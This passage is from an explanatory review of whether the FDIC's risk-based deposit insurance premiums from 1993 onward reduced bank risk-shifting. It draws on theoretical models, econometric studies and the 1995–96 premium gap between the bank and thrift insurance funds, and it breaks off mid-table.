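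Without a surcharge, risk-taking in the model followed a U shape as capital rose. Banks with very little capital put everything into risky loans, because they had little left to lose and a gamble was their best chance of recovering. Banks with somewhat more capital took very little risk, because they could expect to survive if they were careful. Banks at the 6 percent capital requirement could absorb some losses, so they put about 40 percent of their assets into risky loans to earn the higher return.

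Calem and Rob then charged undercapitalized banks in their model an extra 5 basis points, roughly the average difference in the FDIC's 1993 schedule. Banks at the required level of capital did not change their portfolios. Banks with capital between 1.0 and 2.6 percent went from holding at most 15 percent of their assets in risky loans to holding only risky loans. For a bank with 1 percent capital, the chance of failing within a year rose from 0.7 percent to 23 percent.

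Calem and Rob (1996) tested a 10-point difference in an earlier version of the paper, with premiums of 25 and 35 basis points. The results were much the same. Well-capitalized banks did not react, and banks with capital above 0.8 percent and up to 3 percent switched from almost no risky loans to only risky loans. Moderately undercapitalized banks took slightly less risk in some cases.

The surcharge makes weak banks gamble because it reduces what they can earn by being careful. They need profits to rebuild their capital, and the surcharge takes part of those profits. It also makes survival less valuable, since a weak bank expects to pay it until it recovers. If the bank fails, the FDIC bears the loss, so the surcharge lowers the reward for caution more than the reward for gambling.

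The same surcharge should encourage healthy banks to stay healthy, because it makes being undercapitalized more expensive. But the effect is negligible, because a small change in a healthy bank's portfolio hardly affects its chance of becoming undercapitalized. In one case from the 1996 version, cutting the share of a bank's assets in risky loans from 55 to 50 percent raised its chance of still meeting the capital requirement a year later from 78.8 to 79.2 percent.

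For a bank with $100 million of deposits, a surcharge of 10 basis points costs $100,000 a year. Reducing the chance of paying it by 0.365 percentage points saves $365 a year on average. To reduce the chance by that much, the bank would have to move about $5 million from risky loans into the safe asset. If the loans return 0.2 percentage points more than the safe asset on average, as in the 1997 version, the bank would give up about $10,000 a year in income.

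This explanation for healthy banks is convincing because it depends mainly on how rarely severe losses occur. The size of the effect on weak banks is less certain, because the model's banks have such thin profit margins that tiny changes in cost can switch them from caution to gambling. In one calibration without a surcharge, all banks with capital up to 3.8 percent gambled when deposits cost 5 percent, but none did when deposits cost 4.9 percent. Margins at real banks differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a 5-point surcharge would probably push only some weak banks into gambling.

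The model also omits supervision and new capital from outside, both of which could make the surcharge less harmful. Prompt Corrective Action allowed regulators to restrict a weak bank before it could gamble freely. When Calem and Rob let owners put more money into their banks, the surcharge led more owners of undercapitalized banks to do so, which returned those banks to the required capital level and made them less likely to fail. But Calem and Rob doubted that such banks could easily raise money.

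The 1996 version leaves open whether healthy banks would respond differently if they could choose among several kinds of loans, some much riskier than others. Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, note that all formal models in this field greatly simplify banks.

### Risk that the insurer cannot see

A premium can deter a bank only from risks that the insurer can observe. In *Pricing deposit insurance when the insurer measures bank risk with error*, Flannery (1991) considered an insurer that observes those risks imperfectly. Errors weaken deterrence because some risky banks pay too little and some safe banks pay too much.

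Under the 17-point premium, being classed as risky cost the invented bank above $112,000 a year. Suppose the insurer correctly identifies half of the risky banks but also classes one safe bank in ten as risky. Becoming safer then lowers the bank's chance of paying the high premium from 50 percent to 10 percent. This saves it $44,800 a year on average, if we ignore any difference in how safe and risky banks fund themselves. The premium would deter the bank if the insurer classified every bank correctly, but here it doesn't, because the extra risk is worth $60,000.

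The insurer can't rely on banks to say how risky they are, because a risky bank would save money by claiming to be safe. In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) studied an insurer that offers different premiums depending on the capital a bank reports, to get each bank to choose the terms meant for its level of risk. They proved that in a competitive, deregulated banking market this scheme cannot work without a subsidy linked to deposits, unless the insurer is the least risk-averse party in the economy.

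A risky bank will accept the terms designed for it only if they leave it at least as well off as pretending to be safe. Fair premiums and strong competition leave no spare profit to reward honesty. According to Laeven, banks therefore need some profit beyond what competition would allow, either from subsidies or from limits on new entrants. In Calem and Rob's model, higher profits also make banks more careful, because the owners have more to lose.

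Later work found ways to avoid the problem by basing banks' charges on outcomes. In *State-Contingent Regulatory Mechanisms and Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance*, Nagarajan and Sealey (1998) designed charges that depend on a bank's performance relative to the market and can work without a subsidy. The comparison helps because bad times hurt all banks, while hidden risks mainly affect the bank that took them.

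Prescott (2002) argues in *Can Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premiums Control Moral Hazard?* that risk-based premiums cannot control moral hazard alone. The insurer also needs examinations and payments that depend on a bank's results. Marshall and Prescott studied such payments in a model where the regulator should fine low-quality banks that report high returns. An unusually high return at such a bank suggests that it gambled and won. If the bank knows it would lose part of the winnings, the gamble is less attractive.

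Under the FDIC's schedule, a bank could take some risks at no extra premium, although examiners could discover others before they caused losses. A bank whose gamble succeeded added to its capital and could even move into a category with a lower premium.

### What the theories predict for 1993

| Theory | Well-capitalized banks | Undercapitalized banks |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | Little to gain from risk-shifting if capital is high; near the 5% minimum, the gain can exceed the whole 8-point spread | Large gains from risk-shifting, which the premiums barely reduce |
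| Deterrence condition | A 3-point step deters only risks that earn less than 3 basis points of deposits | Steps as small as 1 point deter almost nothing |
| Calem and Rob | No change | More risk, but also more attempts to raise capital |
| Unobserved risk | At most, less of the risk that affects capital or ratings | The same |

None of these theories gives a strong reason to expect the 1993 premiums to have made healthy banks much safer, and all of them are consistent with no change. If healthy banks did become much safer, something else was probably responsible, unless the banks were more sensitive to small costs than any of the models allow.

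The steeper 1996 schedule is a better test. Under Shoukry's condition, the much larger step from 1A to 1C should have deterred some banks that the 1993 step did not. In the 1996 version of their paper, Calem and Rob found that changing the size of the premium difference did not alter their main results. In their model, a steeper schedule would still have no effect on healthy banks and would encourage weak ones to gamble.

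Weak banks are harder to use as a test because there were few of them. At the end of 1995, only 20 members of the bank fund were in the lowest capital group, where the model predicts the most gambling. Prompt Corrective Action might also explain any restraint they showed, so that restraint would not prove that the premiums were harmless.

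## Did banks take less risk after 1993, and were premiums the cause?

Banks held much more capital after 1993, and a study comparing the years before and after the reform found that they shifted less risk to the FDIC. There is little evidence that the premiums caused these changes. The premiums began within weeks of Prompt Corrective Action and tighter capital standards, during a strong recovery. Many weak banks had also rebuilt their capital before the first risk-based premiums came due.

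### How to measure risk-shifting

A bank can make riskier loans without shifting risk to its insurer if its owners add enough capital to absorb the extra losses. In the earlier example, doubling the volatility of a bank with deposits equal to 95 percent of its assets raised the value of its insurance from 0.3 to 19.4 basis points. If the bank also cut its deposits to 90 percent of assets, the value would rise to only 0.6 basis points.

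Researchers therefore look at how the value of the insurance changes when a bank's assets become more volatile, after allowing for any change in its leverage, the share of its assets that it funds with debt. They estimate the insurance value and the volatility from share prices, as Laeven did. The effect has two parts:

β = γ₁ + γ₂ × α

- β is the total change in the insurance value when volatility rises by one percentage point.
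- γ₁ is the change if leverage stays the same.
- γ₂ is the change for each extra percentage point of leverage.
- α is the change in leverage, in percentage points, that accompanies the rise in volatility.

If α is negative, the bank holds more capital as its assets become riskier, usually because supervisors or creditors insist on it. If β is still positive, the extra capital is too small to make up for the extra volatility, and the bank is shifting risk to the insurer.

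Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2002), in *How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting*, estimated these effects for 390 banks in 56 countries during the 1990s. An extra point of volatility added 21.0 basis points to the insurance value if leverage stayed the same. In practice, banks' leverage fell by 0.72 points, which reduced the insurance value by 6.9 basis points, at 9.6 basis points per point of leverage. The owners still gained 14.1 basis points, so the extra capital offset only about a third of the added risk.

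### Risk-shifting before and after the reform

*Risk-Shifting by Federally Insured Commercial Banks* (Hovakimian and Kane, 1996) applied this method to 124 US banks with traded shares from 1985 to 1994, when premiums were flat for most of the period. The median value of the insurance was 0.3 basis points, but the mean was 10 and the maximum was 488, so a few banks received most of the benefit.

An earlier study by Duan, Moreau and Sealey found little risk-shifting at 30 large banks between 1976 and 1986. Hovakimian and Kane argued that its method made banks look more disciplined than they were. That method estimates asset volatility by multiplying the volatility of a bank's shares by equity's share of its assets. When a bank borrows more, equity's share shrinks, which lowers the estimated volatility even if nobody is restraining the bank. In their own sample, Hovakimian and Kane first found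 33 banks whose leverage fell as volatility rose, by more than chance would explain. After they corrected for the problem, only five remained.

They then pooled all the banks and separated out the 10% of observations with the highest leverage, labeling these undercapitalized. The table shows what happened when volatility rose by one percentage point.

| | Change in leverage (percentage points) | Change in insurance value (basis points) |
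|---|---|---|
| All banks | −0.69 | 0.4, not significant |
| Most indebted tenth | +0.29 | 2.7 |
| Other banks | −0.75 | 0.3, not significant |

The most indebted banks gained at the insurer's expense by becoming more volatile, because they borrowed more as their assets became riskier. Banks on average did not gain this way. Hovakimian and Kane concluded that regulators had failed to stop large banks from shifting risk, but these results support that conclusion mainly for banks with little capital.

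Hovakimian and Kane's tests of individual banks provide less evidence. They found significant risk-shifting at 5 of the 124 banks, but a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would flag about six even if none were shifting risk. An alternative version of the test flagged 12. However, they included only banks with at least four years of data, which left out some that failed early, so they may have missed some of the worst cases.

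The gain of 2.7 basis points is close to the 3-point premium step that a 1A bank faced in 1993. On these figures, that step could have offset the gain from a small rise in volatility if the FDIC noticed the rise and moved the bank to another category. For banks already in trouble, some steps were only 1 point.

Fewer than a quarter of the observations come from 1993 and 1994, and the estimates pool the whole decade. They describe the problem that the new premiums had to solve, but don't show whether the premiums solved it. A later version with 123 banks, *Effectiveness of capital regulation at US commercial banks, 1985 to 1994* (Hovakimian and Kane, 2000), found that risk-shifting was also stronger at banks that relied more on insured deposits.

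Chang and Ho (2017), in *Risk-Shifting Behavior at Commercial Banks with Different Deposit Insurance Assessments*, compared US banks before and after the reform, using data through 2008. They found that risk-shifting fell significantly under the risk-based system but did not disappear. It remained strongest at banks with less capital or higher premiums. Larger banks did not shift more risk than smaller ones after the reform.

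This is the most direct evidence that banks' behavior improved. But the comparison reflects everything that changed between the two periods, including the rest of the 1991 law. Chang and Ho also point out that the system did not price risk effectively in the early 2000s, when most banks paid no premium.

Banks that were charged higher premiums kept shifting risk, which is consistent with the riskiest banks having paid far too little. Their continued risk-shifting could also mean only that the FDIC had correctly placed riskier banks in the higher-premium categories.

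### The move into the best category

Banks in the best category, 1A, held 51 percent of the industry's deposits when risk-based premiums began in January 1993 and 86 percent eighteen months later, according to American Banker's *More banks win FDIC's rock-bottom premium*. In the latest half-year, the number of banks paying the lowest rate had risen by 277 to 9,888, while only 49 paid the highest. The newspaper reported that banks had been building capital and improving their ratings to reach the best category.

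That is useful evidence of motive from the time, and it agrees with what the American Bankers Association told the FDIC a year later. But neither source shows how many banks would have raised their capital anyway. FDIC officials were unimpressed by the incentive. John Stone, the agency's head of supervision, told American Banker, "It really is not a risk-based premium system because it's not spread enough."

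A rough calculation suggests that the saving in premiums would by itself have justified raising capital only for banks just short of the well-capitalized threshold. Suppose a bank with $100 million of deposits and $110 million of assets has a leverage ratio one percentage point too low to count as well capitalized. It needs another $1.1 million of capital. If capital costs 5 percentage points more a year than the funding it replaces, the bank must spend $55,000 a year to save $30,000 in premiums. On these assumptions, the saving would cover the expense only for a bank within about half a point of the threshold. For banks further away, it could only add to other reasons for raising capital.

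Examiners' ratings, more than capital, probably kept many large banks out of 1A. At the end of 1992, well-capitalized banks held 87.5 percent of bank assets, while banks in 1A held only 51 percent of deposits a few days later. The FDIC may have used older capital figures to set the first premiums, but the gap seems too large for that to fully explain it. Ratings depend partly on bad loans and earnings, which tend to improve in a recovery even if a bank's managers change nothing.

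Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian (1998), in *The impact of risk-based premiums on FDIC-insured institutions*, studied how bank share prices reacted to announcements in 1991 and 1992 about the reform. They sorted banks into the nine categories that the FDIC later adopted. Shareholder returns at healthy, well-capitalized banks differed significantly from those at weaker banks. Cornett and colleagues concluded that even the first schedule, with its narrow range of premiums, had changed how banks shared the cost of insurance.

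Investors evidently expected the reform to affect strong and weak banks differently. They may have expected the initial 8-point spread in premiums to widen, as many people wanted. They were also learning about Prompt Corrective Action, which was part of the same law and threatened weak banks much more than the premiums did. Changes in share prices show who investors thought would gain or lose, but they don't show that any bank changed its lending.

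### Other changes at the same time

Several reforms arrived close together:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| End of 1990 | First stage of the Basel standards, international rules that set minimum capital according to the risk of a bank's assets |
| December 1991 | Congress passes the law requiring risk-based premiums and Prompt Corrective Action |
| December 1992 | Prompt Corrective Action takes effect |
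| End of 1992 | The Basel minimums rise to their full level |
| January 1, 1993 | Risk-based premiums begin |
| 1993 | Congress puts depositors ahead of a failed bank's other creditors |

The penalties under Prompt Corrective Action were much harsher than the premiums. A bank that fell below adequately capitalized had to submit and carry out a plan to restore its capital, and regulators limited its growth and its entry into new lines of business. If its capital fell further, regulators also restricted the interest it could pay on deposits and its dealings with affiliated companies. Once its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, fell to 2 percent of assets, regulators had to appoint someone to take it over within 90 days. By comparison, when a bank with $100 million of deposits and a good rating dropped from adequately capitalized to the group below, its premiums rose by $30,000 a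 year.

Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, give the number of banks in each group, and each group's share of bank assets, at the end of each year:

| Capital group | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10,725 (43.3%) | 10,989 (87.5%) | 10,752 (96.2%) |
| Adequately capitalized | 807 (45.8%) | 335 (11.7%) | 171 (3.5%) |
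| Undercapitalized | 388 (10.9%) | 142 (0.8%) | 48 (0.3%) |

Most of the improvement came in 1992, before either the premiums or Prompt Corrective Action took effect. Banks knew both were coming, so either could have encouraged them to prepare. Some of the improvement also came from failures and mergers, since the total number of banks fell by 949 over the two years.

Aggarwal and Jacques studied 2,552 banks with at least $100 million of assets to find out whether Prompt Corrective Action had changed their behavior. They compared 1992 and 1993 with 1991, controlling for each bank's size, profits, previous capital and ownership. Banks below the well-capitalized level raised their capital faster in 1992 than in 1991, and most of the estimates for 1993 also showed a faster increase than in 1991.

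These banks also seem to have reduced the risk of their assets. One measure was risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets, which rises when a bank moves from government bonds into business loans. The table gives the yearly change in that share compared with well-capitalized banks, in percentage points:

| Capital group | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequately capitalized | +3.7 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
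| Undercapitalized | +3.7 | −1.6 | −3.7 |

The evidence was weaker when Aggarwal and Jacques measured risk by the volume of bad loans. Undercapitalized banks improved significantly in 1993, but most of the other results could have been due to chance, and adequately capitalized banks got slightly worse in 1992. The risk-weighted measure is also imperfect, because banks had an incentive to raise their capital ratios by choosing assets with low official weights, even if those assets weren't much safer.

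Aggarwal and Jacques attribute the changes to Prompt Corrective Action, but their study cannot separate its effect from that of the premiums because both depended on the same capital groups. They acknowledge that other reforms of the period make the effect of Prompt Corrective Action hard to isolate.

Prompt Corrective Action is the more likely cause among undercapitalized banks, given the size of the penalties and the direction of the change. In Calem and Rob's model, a small premium surcharge led weak banks to make riskier loans. But undercapitalized banks took less risk in 1993 by the risk-weighted measure, so supervision probably outweighed any such effect.

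The case is less clear for banks between the adequately capitalized and well-capitalized thresholds. They did not face the severe restrictions but paid 3 basis points more than well-capitalized banks with the same good rating. They too raised capital and reduced risk-weighted assets. The premium may have been one reason, but Aggarwal and Jacques suggest that these banks wanted a cushion in case losses pushed them below the next threshold. Well-capitalized status also freed a bank from some other regulatory constraints.

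In Japan, regulators restrained risk-shifting without risk-based premiums. Guizani and Watanabe (2011), in *Public Capital, the Deposit Insurance and the Risk-Shifting Incentive*, found that banks shifted risk to a deposit insurer whose premiums did not depend on risk. Well-designed regulation in response to the country's financial crisis then effectively restrained this risk-shifting. So if risk-shifting falls after a package of reforms, risk-based premiums are not necessarily the cause.

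Higher profits also helped US banks rebuild capital. Aggarwal and Jacques estimate that a bank with a return on assets one percentage point higher raised its capital ratio by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more that year. US commercial banks added more than $65 billion of equity between the end of 1991 and the end of 1993, an increase of 28 percent.

Creditors may have mattered more at the largest banks. *What Caused the Bank Capital Build-up of the 1990s?* (Flannery and Rangan, 2004) studied the 100 largest bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, from 1986 to 2001. Their average equity, measured at market prices, rose from 5.8 percent of assets in 1990 to 17.5 percent in 2001. Before about 1994, companies with riskier assets did not hold more equity than others, but afterward they did.

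Flannery and Rangan attribute most of the increase in capital to creditors becoming less confident of a government rescue. The 1991 law made it harder for the FDIC to protect uninsured creditors when a bank failed, and the 1993 law put depositors ahead of other creditors for repayment. Those creditors then had more reason to demand higher interest from risky banks, which could reassure them by holding more capital. Flannery and Rangan estimate that the automatic effect of higher earnings explains less than 3 percent of the increase. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Jacques's finding that profits were important, but the two studies used different measures of capital, and Flannery and Rangan followed only the largest companies over a much longer period.

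Premiums are a poor explanation for why companies held so much capital. By 1994, the average large company had total capital of 13.8 percent of risk-weighted assets, while a bank needed only 10 percent to count as well capitalized. The FDIC gave no discount for capital above that level. Companies might have wanted some margin above the threshold, but that would not explain why those with riskier assets began to hold more capital in the mid-1990s.

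Flannery and Rangan also found that large banking companies took on more risk during the 1990s as regulators let them enter new businesses. Their extra capital protected the FDIC, but their assets did not become safer. So whether banks took less risk depends on whether we mean the risk of their assets or the part of it that the FDIC had to bear.

A convincing test of the premiums would compare similar banks that faced the same capital rules and supervision but paid different rates. Shoukry made such a comparison, using the gap between bank-fund and thrift-fund premiums in 1995 and 1996.

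### Evidence from other countries

Countries price deposit insurance differently, so comparing them is another way to look for an effect. In the 56-country study, Hovakimian and colleagues asked whether banks shifted less risk in countries where premiums varied with risk. They also considered limits on how much of each deposit the insurer covers, and coinsurance, which makes depositors bear part of any loss.

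Where governments had no formal deposit insurance, one extra point of volatility raised the value of their implicit guarantee by about 16 basis points. Formal insurance without any of the three safeguards raised the figure to about 24. Adding risk-based premiums brought it down to about 14, a reduction of two-fifths. That is a large apparent effect, but it shrank considerably in stricter tests:

| Test | Effect of risk-based premiums (basis points) | Significant? | Observations |
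|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | −9.2 | Yes | 1,981 |
| Allowing for political freedom, economic freedom and corruption | −1.5 | No | 1,092 |
| Smaller sample, no correction for which countries choose such premiums | −5.1 | Yes | 928 |
| Same sample, with that correction | −2.1 | No | 928 |
| Only countries that introduced formal insurance during the 1990s | −2.1 | No | 351 |

Countries with capable regulators and honest governments may be more likely to adopt risk-based premiums, and their banks might shift less risk under any premium system. Correcting for this lowered the estimate from 5.1 to 2.1 basis points in the same sample, so the drop was not due to having fewer observations. Coinsurance and coverage limits still had significant effects in both the second and fourth tests (the fifth could not include coinsurance because none of those countries used it). The study is therefore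 better evidence for leaving some risk with depositors than for charging banks according to risk.

The comparison also records only whether a country had risk-based premiums. It treats an 8-point spread between rates the same as a much wider one, so it cannot show how wide the spread has to be to work. The US sample consisted of 19 large banks, whose insurance had an average value of only 0.2 basis points, and even a much better pricing system could hardly have reduced that. The sample did not include the small, weak banks that paid the higher US rates.

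### Profit pressure and insured deposits

The level of premiums might also affect risk. If a bank wants to earn a certain return, any extra cost may push it toward riskier, better-paying assets. Karels and Weber (2004), in *Do Deposit Insurance Premiums Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, looked for this effect in US data from 1972 to 1995. Over that period the average premium, after rebates, rose from about 3 basis points to a peak of 24.4 in 1993.

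Each year they ranked more than 10,000 banks by size and divided them into 20 groups. They measured each group's risk as the variation in return on assets among its banks, divided by the group's average return. Their model treated risk, profit, lending and reliance on deposits as decisions that affect one another. When premiums were higher in one year, measured risk was significantly higher in the next. The result held when the model also treated capital as a decision banks make, but it became weak or insignificant when they excluded the two groups of largest banks.

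This is weak evidence that premiums made banks take more risk. Every group faced the same average premium in a given year, so the 480 observations contain at most 24 different premium rates. The FDIC raised rates in the 1980s and early 1990s because banks were failing, and the conditions behind those failures also made profits more uneven. Using the previous year's premium does not solve this problem, because a banking crisis can last several years.

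The estimate is also implausibly large. It implies that the rise in premiums from 8.3 to 23 basis points between 1989 and 1992 would have raised the risk measure by about 179, as much as the highest value any group recorded in 24 years. The measure becomes extreme when a group's average profit is close to zero, and it once reached −8,061. Karels and Weber report that removing the extreme values did not change their results much, but an effect this large is still hard to believe.

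They may be right about the direction of the effect, but they studied the general cost of insurance, and only 1994 and 1995 in their data followed years with risk-based premiums. Under their theory, the 1993 schedule would look especially unhelpful, because it combined a high basic rate with small rewards for safety. They also found some evidence that banks took less risk once risk-based capital standards were in force, but this result was not significant in every version of the model.

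The idea that profit pressure drives risk-taking also appears in *Rethinking moral hazard* (Pernell and Jung, 2024). Pernell and Jung, who are economic sociologists, question whether insurance makes banks riskier. Insured deposits are a cheap and stable source of money, so a bank with plenty of them may feel less pressure to chase high returns. Using data on US banks from 1994 to 2015, they found that government protection was more often associated with less risk-taking than with more.

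Banks that relied more on insured deposits generally took about the same risk or less, according to Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is*. Banks that grew past $100 billion in assets, and so might expect a rescue, had more capital and lent less recklessly, although they held far more derivatives.

These findings challenge the simple view that insured banks always take as much risk as they can. But cautious banks may prefer to collect small deposits and make ordinary loans, in which case the insurance did not cause their caution. The whole period also came after the reforms of the early 1990s, so if supervision and premiums had already reduced moral hazard, researchers would find less of it than under the flat premium.

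A better test of cause comes from October 2008, when Congress raised the insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Insured deposits rose sharply at some banks but changed little at others, which had few customers with balances above the old limit. Lambert, Noth and Schüwer (2013), in *How do insured deposits affect bank risk?*, found that the more affected banks put more money into risky commercial real estate loans and became riskier than the unaffected ones.

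Banks did not choose this increase in coverage, so the result is less likely to reflect how cautious or reckless they already were. The crisis may have affected the two groups differently in other ways, but the finding is still stronger evidence about cause than an association between insured deposits and safety. It suggests that extra insurance can encourage risk-taking even when premiums vary with risk.

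## Did banks that faced a steeper premium schedule in 1995 and 1996 become safer?

Banks under the steeper schedule moved into cheaper premium categories more often than thrifts under the old one, and they fell out of the best category less often. Shoukry attributes this to the premiums and concludes that small differences in rates may be enough to discourage risk-taking. His evidence that premiums reduce profits is strong, but it comes from a gap of about 20 basis points between the two insurance funds. The premium increase for dropping one step from the best category also stayed at 3 basis points under the steeper schedule, so its steepness may not explain much of the improvement.

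### Why the two funds charged different rates

The bank fund refilled quickly because the banks recovered. The FDIC's problem list fell from more than 1,000 institutions in the fall of 1992 to 472 at the end of 1993. With fewer failures to pay for, the fund kept most of what it collected, and it passed its target in May 1995.

On March 31, 1995, the thrift fund held $2.2 billion, or 31 cents per $100 of insured deposits, according to the FDIC's *Assessments; Retention of Existent Assessment Rate Schedule for SAIF-Member Institutions* (1995). It needed another $6.6 billion to reach the target of $1.25 per $100.

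Much of the shortfall came from the cost of the earlier savings-and-loan crisis. Until the end of 1992, the law diverted all premiums paid by the thrift fund's members to other uses. From 1993 the fund kept some of the money, but the Financing Corporation had first claim on up to $793 million a year to pay interest on its bonds. Congress had created the corporation in 1987 to borrow money for the thrifts' previous insurer. The FDIC expected the interest payments to take 45 percent of the thrift fund's premium income in 1995, or about 11 of the 23.7 basis points that members paid on average. The deposits on which the fund could charge premiums also shrank, from $948 billion in 1989 to $711 billion in 1994.

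The FDIC expected the thrift fund to reach its target in 2002 at the earliest. The law allowed it to cut the average thrift rate to 18 basis points, but it projected that this would delay the target until 2005 and leave too little for the bond interest as early as 1996. The fund had also become responsible for failed thrifts in July 1995, and a single large failure could have made it insolvent. So the FDIC kept thrift-fund rates at 23 to 31 basis points while it cut the rates for banks.

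In the second half of 1995, institutions in category 1A paid 4 basis points if they belonged to the bank fund and 23 if they belonged to the thrift fund. In 1996, bank-fund members in 1A paid only the legal minimum, while the thrift-fund rate stayed at 23. Over those eighteen months, a 1A institution with $100 million of deposits paid about $22,000 in regular premiums to the bank fund or $345,000 to the thrift fund.

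Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in August 1995 that the government was trying to enforce two prices for the same deposit insurance. He put the extra cost to institutions insured by the thrift fund at about $1.4 billion a year, or 18 percent of their 1994 pretax income.

Congress ended the disparity with the 1996 law, which refilled the thrift fund through a one-time charge of 65.7 basis points on the deposits its members held in March 1995. The fund's new schedule dates from October 1996, but Shoukry treats its members as paying the old rates until the end of the year. So he counts six quarters of unequal premiums, from July 1995 to December 1996.

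### Why the gap makes a better test

A comparison of banks before and after 1993 cannot separate the effect of the premiums from the effects of the other reforms and the recovery. In 1995 and 1996, members of both funds faced the same capital thresholds, supervisory ratings and national economy, so if the recovery alone made institutions safer, it should have helped both groups. A difference in risk that appeared when the premiums diverged would be much better evidence that the premiums mattered.

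Within a single schedule, banks pay high premiums because the FDIC already considers them risky, so comparing them with banks that pay low premiums can't separate the effect of the premium from the risk that led to it. While the schedules differed, institutions with the same capital and rating paid different rates, which solves this problem.

Institutions had little control over which rate they got. Congress had frozen transfers between the funds in 1989, and a thrift that became a bank stayed in the thrift fund. The date of the cut depended on when the bank fund as a whole reached its target.

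Thrifts and banks were different kinds of business, which is the obvious weakness of comparing them. In early 1995 the average thrift-fund member had half its assets in home mortgages, compared with about a sixth at the average bank-fund member. The two had nonetheless grown more alike since the early 1980s, when Congress let thrifts move beyond housing. Thrifts could hold up to 40 percent of their assets in commercial mortgages, 30 percent in consumer loans and 10 percent in commercial loans, and by 1992 commercial banks held more mortgages in total than thrifts did.

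### How Shoukry made the groups comparable

Shoukry began with institutions that operated from 1993 through 1997 without changing owners, charter or insurance fund, and left out those founded in 1992 or later. He then estimated each institution's propensity score, the probability that it belonged to the thrift fund given its size, loans, funding, profits, capital and CAMELS rating before the gap opened. He dropped institutions with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 because they had few counterparts in the other fund.

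That left 565 thrift-fund members and 539 bank-fund members. The table gives averages for the first quarter of 1995:

| | All bank-fund members | All thrift-fund members | Selected bank-fund members | Selected thrift-fund members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 10,589 | 1,807 | 539 | 565 |
| Home mortgages, share of assets | 17.3% | 50.1% | 39.5% | 46.5% |
| Commercial and industrial loans, share of assets | 9.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
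| All loans and leases, share of assets | 56.4% | 66.1% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Leverage ratio | 10.8% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Return on assets | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The selection kept only about 5 percent of bank-fund members, the ones that most resembled thrifts, and this removed most of the difference in lending. The results therefore apply more directly to mortgage lenders than to ordinary commercial banks.

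The selected institutions also had an average leverage ratio of about 10 percent, twice the minimum for a well-capitalized bank. With that much capital, most of them probably had little to gain from risk-shifting, whatever premium they paid.

To measure the effect of the gap, Shoukry used this equation:

yᵢₜ = α + β × (Thriftᵢ × Afterₜ) + γxᵢₜ + cᵢ + dₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the outcome, such as return on assets, for institution i in quarter t.
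- Thriftᵢ is 1 for a thrift-fund member and 0 for a bank-fund member.
- Afterₜ is 1 from the third quarter of 1995 and 0 before it.
- xᵢₜ is a set of controls, including size, age, loan mix, capital and CAMELS rating, and γ measures their effects.
- cᵢ captures lasting differences between institutions, and dₜ captures whatever affected all of them in a given quarter.
- α is a constant, and εᵢₜ is the part that the equation leaves unexplained.

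The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed at thrift-fund members than at bank-fund members after the rates diverged. If a thrift was always less profitable than a bank, that difference does not affect β, because cᵢ accounts for it.

This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if their premiums had stayed equal. Shoukry relaxed that assumption with a synthetic control method, which uses the bank-fund members to estimate what each thrift-fund member would have earned without the premium gap. It lets institutions respond differently to shared influences, such as a change in interest rates.

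### What the gap did to profits

In Shoukry's preferred estimate, thrift-fund members' return on assets fell 16.5 basis points relative to bank-fund members'. That was about a fifth of what thrift-fund members had been earning just before the gap opened. His other estimates ranged from 16.9 to 20.9 basis points. He used data only through June 1996 because the special charge later that year would have distorted the comparison.

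The size of the effect is plausible. The gap between the 1A rates averaged 21 basis points over those four quarters, and the selected thrift-fund members had deposits equal to roughly 84 percent of their assets. The premium gap should therefore have cost them about 17.6 basis points of assets before tax, which is close to the estimate. But return on assets is normally measured after tax, and tax relief at 35 percent would lower the expected cost to about 11 basis points. That is barely within the estimate's margin of error, about 11 to 22 basis points, so something else may have added to the gap in returns.

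Either way, most thrift-fund members could not avoid the cost, even though they replaced some deposits with borrowing that carried no premium.

The largest thrifts were an exception. In the 2021 working-paper version, Shoukry found virtually no effect on their profits. He suggested that they may have relied less on deposits to begin with, or been better at shifting their funding. He warned that risk-based premiums might therefore work less well on large institutions, whose failures can cost the insurer far more.

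### Did riskier banks earn more?

A higher premium deters risk only if it costs the bank more than the risk would earn. To estimate what risk earned, Shoukry looked at selected institutions that paid the lowest rate, 23 basis points, between January 1993 and June 1995. Since they all paid the same rate, differences in their premiums could not affect the result. He tested four measures of risk, one at a time, using 9,004 quarterly observations:

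| Difference between institutions or over time | Associated change in return on assets (basis points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk-based capital ratio one percentage point higher | +1.6 | Weakly |
| Tier 1 risk-based capital ratio one percentage point higher | +1.6 | Weakly |
| Leverage ratio one percentage point higher | +8.9 | Yes |
| CAMELS rating of 2 instead of 1 | +1.7 | No |

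Institutions with more capital earned more, and those with the weaker rating did not earn clearly more or less than those with the stronger one. When Shoukry tested thrift-fund members separately, those rated 2 earned slightly more than those rated 1, but the evidence was weak, and the difference was roughly a tenth of the profit that thrift-fund members lost to higher premiums.

The premium gap cost thrift-fund members 16.5 basis points of return, while extra risk seemed to earn them nothing on average. Shoukry concluded that taking more risk was not worth a higher premium, and that "relatively minor differentials" might be enough to prevent excessive risk-taking. Nearly all institutions were in the cheapest category, which he saw as further support, although he noted that being in that category brought other regulatory benefits too.

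### Would minor differences be enough?

The profit result came from a difference of about 21 basis points, which is not minor by the standards of the 1993 schedule. If the effect on profit is proportional to the premium, smaller differences would have cost thrift-fund members much less:

| Difference in premium (basis points) | Lower return on assets (basis points) | Share of thrift-fund members' return |
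|---|---|---|
| 21: average gap between the funds | 16.5 | 20% |
| 17: 1A to 1C, 1996 schedule | 13.4 | 16% |
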